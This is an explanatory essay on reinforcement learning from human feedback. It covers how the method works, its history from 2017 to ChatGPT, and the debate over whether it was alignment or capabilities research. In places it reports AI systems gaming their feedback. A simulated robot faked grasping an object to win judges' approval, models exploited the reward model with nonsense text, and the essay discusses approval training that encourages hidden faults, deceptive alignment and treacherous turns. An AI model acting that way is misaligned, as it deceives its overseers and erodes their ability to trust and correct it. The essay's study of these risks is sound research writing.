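# Was RLHF alignment research or capabilities research? How the verdict changed after ChatGPT

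## How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, many of them working on safety, developed the method for modern neural networks from 2017 onward. They presented it as progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way, in November 2022, critics increasingly described RLHF as capabilities research that had removed an obstacle to selling AI. Opinion only partly reversed, because some people had made this criticism before ChatGPT, and Paul Christiano, the method's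 best-known developer, still stood behind his work on it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Which description is right depends partly on how the method works.

### The base model and supervised fine-tuning

A language model begins as a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, mostly from the web. It can hold a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, fragments of federal legislation and a note about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and related training, answers the same prompt in two sentences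 and stops.

Most of the standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 language model to follow written requests. The resulting model was called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the labellers and others from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's web interface. The team then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers token by token. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses no reward signal and teaches the model that a question calls for an answer.

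Imitation is limited because a demonstration gives the model one acceptable answer without showing how much worse another would have been. Someone also has to be able to produce the demonstration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could easily demonstrate the joint movements or write a formula that rewarded them, but people could recognise a better attempt.

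### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts, so each prompt yielded between six and 36 comparisons.

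Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. The developers' remedy is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They fit those numbers to the comparisons with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

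$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's reward increases relative to B's. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, because $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

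Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the preferred answer. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so an unexpected choice narrows the gap between the two rewards by more than an expected choice widens it.

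The reward model is only a rough guide to human preferences. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some labellers' judgments predicted the preferences of the others about 70% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The fine-tuned language model now receives a prompt and writes an answer, which the reward model scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in the classic recipe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labels anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 customer prompts.

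If the developers optimise only the score, the language model can produce nonsense. The reward model learned from a limited range of text, and outside that range it can give high scores by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from such a test run, in which the language model continued a sentence from a love story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

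For this reason developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it would have done so before reinforcement learning began. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the literature calls this a KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*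 (2020) gives the main reason for it: the penalty stops the model from producing outputs too unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Suppose answers A and B again have rewards of 2 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value that *REBEL* (2024), a paper on an alternative training algorithm, gives for its summarisation experiments. At the start of training, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal, so the logarithm is zero and each answer keeps its full reward. Suppose training then makes both answers more likely, raising A's logarithm to 30 and B's to 4. A's penalised score is 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5, and B's is 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.8. A still has the higher reward, but further training will now favour B. In an answer of a hundred tokens, the logarithm reaches 30 if the probability of each token rises by an average of only about 35%.

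Ouyang and colleagues added one more term, which rewarded the model for predicting text like that in its original training data. Without this term, RLHF lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches RLHF as a Bradley–Terry reward model followed by PPO with a KL penalty. In conversation, people use the name more loosely. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* observed that some writers mean only PPO against a reward model, while others include any reinforcement learning method in which human ratings supply the reward. The looser sense includes fine-tuning a model on the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and some disagreements about what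 RLHF achieved come from this difference in definition. RLHF is also no longer central to training. Lambert describes it as one component of post-training, the set of steps that turn a base model into a product, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers disagree about what it covers, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the definition has long been "vague and confusing". They aimed to build a model that acts as its users intend, and in practice they looked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Other researchers care mainly about systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not directly address the problems that arise only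 with such systems, though they regarded RLHF as a building block for several proposals to address them.

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or makes their existing abilities easier to use. Much of the argument about RLHF concerns the second kind of work. Lambert describes a common view of post-training as elicitation, in which the base model already has most of the ability and later training draws it out. He thinks this view fits lighter recipes better than the heavy training of the newest models. Elicitation can still raise scores substantially. OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, went from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when its developers changed mainly the post-training. Someone who counts only new abilities could call that a modest contribution to capabilities, though a customer deciding whether to pay for the model would probably disagree.

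Critics of safety research often speak of "capabilities externalities", meaning the general AI progress that a project causes as a side effect, whatever its purpose. Ouyang and colleagues instead classified the work by its purpose, so two teams could run the same procedure and only one would be doing alignment research. In a footnote, they observe that companies routinely fine-tune models on human data to improve performance on their own use case, whereas the InstructGPT team aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

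The procedure cannot separate alignment work from capabilities work, because a comparison records which answer a labeller chose but not why. A labeller might prefer one answer about cleaning a bathroom because it warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, which rewards harmlessness, and one answer to a programming question because its code runs, which rewards competence. The reward model receives both choices in the same form and learns to score both sorts of answer higher, and the language model then learns to produce both.

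Developers can vary the instructions to labellers and the choice of prompts. For InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers marked 0.4% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as containing an explicit safety constraint, and 26.3% as containing an explicit constraint of some other kind, such as a limit on length. These figures understate the role of safety somewhat, since a labeller could prefer the less harmful answer to a prompt with no safety constraint. Still, customers mostly wanted ordinary help with writing and questions, and the training reflected that. Greater obedience also had a drawback, since InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size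 when researchers instructed the models to be maximally biased.

The developers of RLHF were open about its relevance to both capabilities and alignment. Christiano and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by observing that many tasks have goals too complex to write down as a reward function, and that overcoming this could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". A paragraph later they linked the same difficulty to worries about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Later surveys also discussed both. Kaufmann and Weng (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe enhancing the performance of intelligent systems while also improving their alignment with human values. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, were less comfortable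 with the combination and called for a critical examination of how RLHF as an "alignment strategy" relates to RLHF as an "engineering tool".

### From 2017 to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained simpler agents on human ratings for years. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied it to language models in September 2019, and the work on summarisation followed in September 2020. Ouyang and colleagues published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year and called it a sibling of InstructGPT in the announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022). OpenAI had trained it by the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. For the demonstrations, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing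 both the user and the assistant.

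## How the work was classified before ChatGPT

### Human feedback outside safety research

Work on training computer programs with human judgements began outside safety research. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, published a method called TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict the signals and takes the action it expects the person to approve of most. Knox and Stone tried the method on Tetris and on a standard control exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They wanted people who could not program to be able to teach a computer a task, and they wanted the computer to learn it in fewer attempts than a program that learned only from the game's score.

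A few years later, several European groups replaced scores with comparisons, an approach they called preference-based reinforcement learning. Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and their colleagues used the example of cancer treatment. A conventional program that plans treatment needs one number for a patient's death and another for the size of a tumour, and any relative weighting of the two is arbitrary, but a doctor can still judge which of two courses of treatment turned out better. In France, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag trained simple agents on an expert's preferences between attempts at a task.

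Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group. The earlier experiments used small problems and a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, whereas the 2017 team had a neural network learn the reward. The 2017 team was also concerned about safety, a concern the earlier researchers had not expressed. If the procedure alone made RLHF alignment research, a program that learned Tetris in 2009 would also count as alignment research.

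### Christiano's reason for the project

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by their likely consequences, and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. He did not expect the simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until nobody could correct it any longer, which is known as a treacherous turn. He wanted to work on remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people supervise a system with help from earlier AI systems that take on parts of the problem.

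Christiano later recalled that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, had no interest in those difficulties because they thought human judgements were too expensive for the basic strategy to work. A program learning a video game may take millions of steps, and people can't rate them all. Christiano took up RLHF to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough, so that people would start working on what came next. He considered using artificial feedback generated by a formula, which would have tested the same point more cheaply, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

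Christiano gave this account in 2023, when people were already blaming him for the results, so it needs some support from earlier documents. The 2017 paper supports the part about the amount of human oversight required. In the abstract, Christiano and colleagues presented their main achievement as reducing that oversight enough to make it practical for modern reinforcement learning. In the conclusion, they looked forward to powerful systems that serve complex human values instead of simple goals that are easy to program.

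The experiments tested whether a program could learn from a small amount of human feedback. Christiano and colleagues hid the real reward from the program, trained it only on comparisons, and then measured how well it did on that reward. People judged less than 1% of what the program did. On simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with about 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The program failed to get past the first level of Q*bert. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than a program trained on the score, because the human judges rewarded it for getting nearer to other cars before it had learned to pass them.

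OpenAI announced the work in June 2017 as a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team and a step towards safe AI, on the grounds that people who write goals by hand often get them slightly wrong. The announcement also described a failure of the new method. A simulated robot had learned to put its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, because the judges rewarded it for appearing to grasp the object. Critics of RLHF later emphasized this kind of error.

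### From games to language

Christiano had intended to move to language models almost immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a language model researcher at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to study the problem. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Irving built the team that produced *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in 2019.

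In that paper, Daniel Ziegler and his co-authors first trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, to continue a passage of fiction in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. They used a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After training on 5,000 human judgements of tone, the model wrote continuations that people preferred to the original GPT-2's 86% of the time, and to those of a version trained on an existing automatic measure of sentiment 77% of the time.

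Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 judgements, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. This kept the summaries accurate, and labellers in a hurry rewarded accuracy they could check at a glance. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" and treated the result as a warning about the quality of human feedback.

Another of the team's mistakes was a coding error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting into nonsense. Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping its English fluent. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model produced a great deal of it while the team slept.

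OpenAI said in its announcement that its motive was to bring safety techniques closer to the general task of machines talking to people, which it considered essential for learning about human values. None of the immediate results made anyone safer, and the team did not claim otherwise.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) largely solved the copying problem. Nisan Stiennon and his co-authors stayed in closer contact with their labellers, checked their work more carefully and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. This is the earliest clear evidence that human feedback could improve a language model more than a large increase in size, and the comparison was with supervised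 fine-tuning, not with a base model.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that as they optimized harder against the reward model, human ratings of the summaries rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They wrote that the method would work on any task where people could judge the quality of the output, and that a malicious developer could use it to make a model more persuasive or manipulative. They said their own motive was to align machine learning with its designers' preferences.

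By then Irving had left for DeepMind and Christiano had taken over the team. Christiano recalled that they polished the summarisation work until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others kept working on harder problems, including tasks too long for a person to check unaided. InstructGPT therefore grew out of a group that was already described as an alignment team. In a 2021 podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan introduced Christiano as the former head of OpenAI's "language model alignment team".

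### What InstructGPT beat

Ouyang and colleagues reported how often labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to another model's. The meaning of each figure depends on which model InstructGPT was compared with. All the models in this table have 175 billion parameters.

| Comparison model | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, given only the customer's prompt | 85% (±3) |
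| GPT-3, with examples of good behaviour placed before the prompt | 71% (±4) |
| The paper's baseline, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73.4% (±2) |

The first row compares a product with a raw base model. The second gives the base model the kind of help a skilled user would have given it in 2021. Only the third isolates what reinforcement learning added, because both models in that row had already learned from the labellers' demonstrations.

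The figures in the last two rows look reversed. Labellers on the whole rated the supervised model above GPT-3 with examples, so InstructGPT should have won less often against the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues gave the 73.4% in a separate passage, about models trained on public collections of instructions, so it is unwise to subtract one row from another. Still, labellers preferred the model with RLHF to every alternative, and the 85% figure overstates what RLHF did by itself.

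The same caution applies to the most quoted result. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 was untuned, whereas InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the two steps and can't by itself show how much reinforcement learning contributed to ChatGPT.

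InstructGPT was also more truthful on some measures. On TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When researchers asked for respectful answers, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

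Supervised fine-tuning appears to account for some of InstructGPT's safety gains over GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT gave results for all three models, pooled across model sizes. The rate of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA was 22% for GPT-3, 21% for the supervised model and 41% for InstructGPT, so that improvement apparently came entirely from reinforcement learning. The rate of invented information fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 8% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 17% for InstructGPT. By that measure, supervised fine-tuning produced the safety gain and RLHF reversed part of it. Toxicity hardly differed between the supervised model and InstructGPT.

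RLHF had other drawbacks. It lowered performance on reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French, a loss known as the alignment tax. Even with added training on ordinary text, InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. It also accepted false premises, and could give reasons when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was, at the time, more cost-effective than building larger models. Training on human feedback had made language models more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size had, and it cost a small fraction of the original training. They meant this as good news for alignment, but a company interested only in helpful models could have followed the same advice.

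### How OpenAI counted the result

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, some weeks before the paper came out. The company argued that models trained only to predict text "aren't aligned with their users", and it used RLHF to make them "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers and described this as the first time its alignment research had gone into a product.

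A less noticed passage in the announcement is close to what critics would say a year later. OpenAI wrote that one way to think of the training was that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with a prompt. The procedure could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. This is elicitation in the terms of the previous section, although OpenAI called it alignment.

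RLHF fit Christiano's definition of alignment. He told Filan that he meant "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. A model that can write a good summary but rambles instead fails that test, if one is willing to say that such a model tries to do anything. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer code, had already applied the idea to a commercial system. Codex tended to write worse code when the code in its prompt had subtle bugs, and the Codex team counted this as misalignment because the model was capable of better. By that standard, correcting misalignment nearly always makes a model more useful.

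The habit of calling one model "more aligned" than another spread from the InstructGPT announcement and the Codex paper, according to participants in the online discussion *To be fair, the alignment community has caused some confusion*. Researchers were already using this language among themselves before ChatGPT, and for a model that only programmers and a few businesses were buying. This is evidence against the common belief that companies adopted the language to sell chatbots.

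In August 2022 Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's general plan in *Our approach to alignment research*. They called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning its deployed models. They repeated the comparison with a model a hundred times larger and added that the fine-tuning had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback. They thought this showed that plenty of easy progress could be made on alignment, and they hoped other companies would invest in it too.

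OpenAI counted InstructGPT as real progress on alignment, but only as a first step. It acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful requests. It also did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It planned to build on RLHF with models that help people evaluate other models, and eventually with models that do alignment research.

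Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, classified the work the same way that month in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), listing InstructGPT among the company's recent alignment research. He estimated that about 100 of the company's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. He also distinguished "practical alignment", making OpenAI's current models as aligned as possible, from "scalable alignment", finding methods for models beyond human supervision.

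Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of the essay, but Hilton said the views were his own. In March 2026 he added a note warning that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. The essay is still good evidence of how a well-placed employee classified the work in 2022.

### Objections made at the time

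Some outsiders immediately noticed the commercial side of RLHF. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short undated note that describes InstructGPT as having come out "recently", the researcher Eric Chu called it fantastic work and expected it to be a big deal. He wrote that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because a model with about a hundredth of the parameters had performed equally well. That was a rather generous reading of the result, since labellers' preferences on customers' prompts don't establish equal performance at everything.

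John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave a harsher verdict in the comments under *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He thought fewer than 30 people at OpenAI were doing alignment research. He wrote that all of the RLHF work was "basically capabilities work which makes alignment harder in the long term", but that it was presented as alignment.

Wentworth's reason was that training on approval encourages deception. It favours any behaviour that people rate highly, and one way to earn a high rating is to hide what they would dislike. The model need not understand people or plan anything, because training will reinforce a habit that conceals a fault even by accident. Wentworth also expected fewer visible failures, so developers would miss warnings before the systems became dangerous.

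Another participant offered what he called the naive case for RLHF. He argued that people are bad at writing down what they want as a formula, and that if a learned reward is less wrong than a handwritten one, developers can optimise it harder before something breaks. Wentworth thought this was reasonable, but objected that nobody knows how much optimisation is too much, and that developers are less likely to notice they have passed the limit with a learned reward.

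Wentworth also said he suspected that the researchers had chosen prestigious, well-paid machine learning work and found the safety justification afterwards. Christiano objected that plenty of machine learning researchers considered Wentworth's own work useless and could accuse him of only pretending to do alignment. It would be more accurate to say that both sides were working on alignment but disagreed about what would help.

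Christiano then described conversations he had with the OpenAI team behind WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, before the project began. The team had asked whether the risks were serious, and he believed the project would probably not have happened if the arguments against it had been more convincing. Wentworth accepted this as proof that he had been wrong about the team's motives. He granted that they were trying to solve the problem and apologised, but he still thought RLHF makes alignment harder.

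In another online exchange, a critic told Christiano that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 at many tasks but not more aligned. The exchange probably predates ChatGPT's release, since neither of them mentioned the chatbot and their main example was InstructGPT. The critic thought that most of InstructGPT's machinery still produced text like its training data, with a few habits added by human feedback, and that nobody knew what either model was trying to do, if anything. In the critic's view, any AI company now had an easy way to train away the visible symptoms of misalignment without fixing the causes.

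Christiano answered that by "more aligned" he meant that on many inputs GPT-3 was not trying to do what the user wanted and InstructGPT mostly was, to the extent that it was trying to do anything. He agreed that such models were hardly capable enough for the question to have a definite answer. The disagreement was over the definition of "aligned", so no measurement of InstructGPT could have settled it.

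After ChatGPT, a somewhat different objection became common, that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI and so brought in money and competitors. The main source for this argument before ChatGPT is Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He told Christiano in early 2023 that he had been making it to people for two years, and that in those conversations people's opinion of the work had depended mainly on whether they thought RLHF was relieving a bottleneck to commercialisation. He recalled that Christiano had replied that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it.

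Habryka said he might be misremembering the details. Christiano did not deny that the conversations took place. He said he had always thought that somebody would develop RLHF sooner or later, and that it was worth doing before it mattered commercially, to start on the next problem. Habryka's account is plausible, but he gave it after ChatGPT had made the commercial argument look strong, so it deserves less weight than a dated prediction would.

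### How much agreement there was to reverse

From 2017 to August 2022, OpenAI's documents consistently presented RLHF as safety work and later as alignment work. The company began doing so when its models could do little more than play Atari games or copy sentences out of news articles, so it did not invent the label to advertise ChatGPT. But most of the people applying the label were doing the work themselves, and they agreed partly because several of them had written papers together.

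Alignment researchers outside OpenAI had no consensus on how to classify RLHF. Wentworth publicly gave a blunt opinion of it three months before ChatGPT, and another participant in the same thread agreed. Nobody appears to have surveyed the field at the time, so we don't know how widely their view was shared. Other machine learning researchers had less reason to care about the classification, and some, like Chu, simply saw RLHF as a method that worked.

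Expert opinion therefore shifted after November 2022 but did not reverse. An existing minority view gained supporters, and its main argument changed from deception to commercial benefit. OpenAI had already published most of the evidence for the commercial argument in January 2022, when it reported that a little human feedback could help its customers more than making a model a hundred times larger.

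## Paul Christiano's defence: a justified first step

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. He had left OpenAI two years earlier and was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work. He wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, but that RLHF research is not automatically good and people should reject any "vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. Readers interpreted the essay so differently that he later added a clarifying footnote.

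### The premises

Christiano expected most disagreements about RLHF to stem from background beliefs he had held since 2015. He still thought the simplest plausible plans for alignment involve training a system on people's ratings of its actions. The alternatives he had in mind were writing down human values as a formula, or defining a safe property in advance, such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction. Someone who prefers one of those alternatives has much less reason to value RLHF.

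He also still expected misjudged consequences and treacherous turns to cause trouble for simple versions of his plan, perhaps making them fail completely. He was unsure whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research. Even if they became fatal early, many of the proposed remedies would still have the same basic structure as RLHF, because the system would learn from expensive evaluations.

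Much of the defence depends on this last point. If the remedies need the same machinery, RLHF is useful even to someone certain that RLHF alone will fail.

Christiano described one such remedy in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, on 11 December 2022. One part of a model proposes plans, and people reward or penalise it for the consequences they expect. To predict these consequences, they question a second part of the model, which developers train on people's judgements of whether its answers are accurate. Both parts receive the same data and learn from human evaluations, so building the system would require something like RLHF.

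Alfour doubted that the supervising part would keep up with the planning part. If the supervisor could judge plans only up to a day ahead and the planner learned to plan years ahead, the planner could propose something disastrous in the long run and the supervisor would approve it. Christiano replied that Alfour had not explained how the planner learned to do this, and that the supervisor could probably learn it the same way. Alfour thought the planner would pick up new strategies by acting in the real world, where its training would constrain it less. Christiano did not see why this would stop the supervisor from keeping up. If Alfour is right, human evaluation fails at about the time it matters most, and RLHF was a first step towards an approach that does not work.

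### Why start with the basic version

Christiano argued that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time. Before anyone had implemented RLHF, a researcher who wanted to study a subtler danger had to argue that RLHF would not prevent it. Christiano thought this argument would persuade few people, since nobody had observed the danger and existing models misbehaved in plenty of more ordinary ways.

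He also thought researchers could make reasonable guesses about how RLHF would eventually fail, but would learn more by building and studying it. In one small example, OpenAI's simulated robot learned to appear to grasp an object. A critic could have predicted that kind of error, but running the method showed that it happened and what it looked like. Christiano believed the uncertainties were large and that the safety community was "taking weak arguments too seriously".

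Trying the basic method could also show which other projects were unnecessary. Christiano thought much earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF already solves and missed the important ways RLHF fails. When a reader asked for an example, he named inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from indirect evidence such as their behaviour. Its main advantage is often that it needs less data. If people can supply enough direct comparisons, that advantage matters little, and the system's conclusions about their preferences are predictably worse than RLHF's. Christiano allowed that the method might overcome some of RLHF's limits, but he thought most researchers in the area were not careful to target those limits.

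Christiano named debate and recursive reward modelling as proposals that build directly on RLHF. In debate, a human judge's verdict supplies the reward. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI assistants on human feedback, use them to help people evaluate a system doing a harder task, then repeat the process with even harder tasks. He considered these plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people, but did not claim that they would work for systems far beyond that.

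Christiano's remaining argument was that alignment researchers need practical skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that some of these plans are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps if they learn from each step. He worried that if the alignment community avoided any problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps avoided engineering altogether, its members would have great difficulty implementing their own ideas.

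The case for the 2017 project is stronger than the case for the work that followed. By 2017 standards, learning a task from comparisons covering less than 1% of a program's behaviour was good evidence that human feedback was affordable. The first attempts with language went badly, so language needed a separate test, and the same reasoning extends to the summarisation work of 2019 and 2020. It gives less support to making that work ready for production. The argument from practical skill could justify that too, but it could justify almost any engineering on language models, including work that nobody calls alignment research.

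### If the whole approach fails

Christiano answered several objections in the essay. He thought that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time and that avoiding it would lead to more abrupt progress later. He also denied that RLHF hides problems from researchers and thought it was probably no less safe than imitation.

Some critics also think that no plan based on human evaluation can produce safe systems, and that working on RLHF obscures this. Christiano agreed that this would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF" to the extent that it was true, because most of the benefits he had claimed would not be real.

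Christiano did not think the critics had proved their case. Almost all their arguments apply to systems beyond human level, and he thought it was unclear how far beyond. Imperfect methods might therefore work long enough for AI to help with the remaining problems. He also considered it an open empirical question whether simple countermeasures would prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. He thought the existing arguments made deceptive alignment plausible but could not justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He also thought fundamental improvements to RLHF might be possible.

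A 50% chance of deceptive alignment would be a strong reason not to deploy a powerful system, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid research, because a method with an even chance of working is worth investigating if the alternatives are no better. To defend his work at OpenAI, Christiano only needed to show that the method was worth investigating. Someone who thinks its chance of success is close to zero will reasonably reject the defence, even if Christiano's account of the history is accurate.

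### Which later work counts

Christiano wanted researchers to justify new work on RLHF by arguing that it helps address an important failure. One of his examples was training AI systems to answer more accurately when people cannot easily judge the answer and no other feedback is available. Ordinary RLHF is weak there because labellers can reward an answer only for seeming right. He suggested giving people better tools, or studying whether accuracy learned on questions with known answers carries over to questions without known answers.

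Another example was building small, controlled versions of failures that could eventually be catastrophic. Researchers might train a weak AI system under a weak overseer and see whether it behaves well until it can overpower the overseer, then abruptly starts cheating to get more reward. Christiano thought such a demonstration would be extremely compelling to most machine learning researchers and would let them test remedies.

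A commenter compared such experiments to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Christiano thought a weak system defeating a weak overseer would add little risk. For more dangerous experiments, he favoured weighing the potential harms against the benefits, with outside oversight because researchers tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

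Another commenter worried that a realistic demonstration might advance capabilities. For example, a system might discover how to cheat only after researchers reward it for exploring its surroundings. If it then becomes much more effective, the researchers have learned something about deception but have also shown other developers that rewarding exploration works. Christiano expected the trade-off to be acceptable in most cases, since the experiment depends on giving a weak system a motive to cheat and does not need a new source of ability.

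Christiano's criterion is stricter than that of Ouyang and colleagues, who classified research by its purpose. A team that used RLHF to make a chatbot more entertaining would not meet it, even if its members cared about safety. Work to stop a model from stating obvious untruths could meet it if the team could clearly identify those untruths as an alignment problem, for instance because the model had the right information and did not use it.

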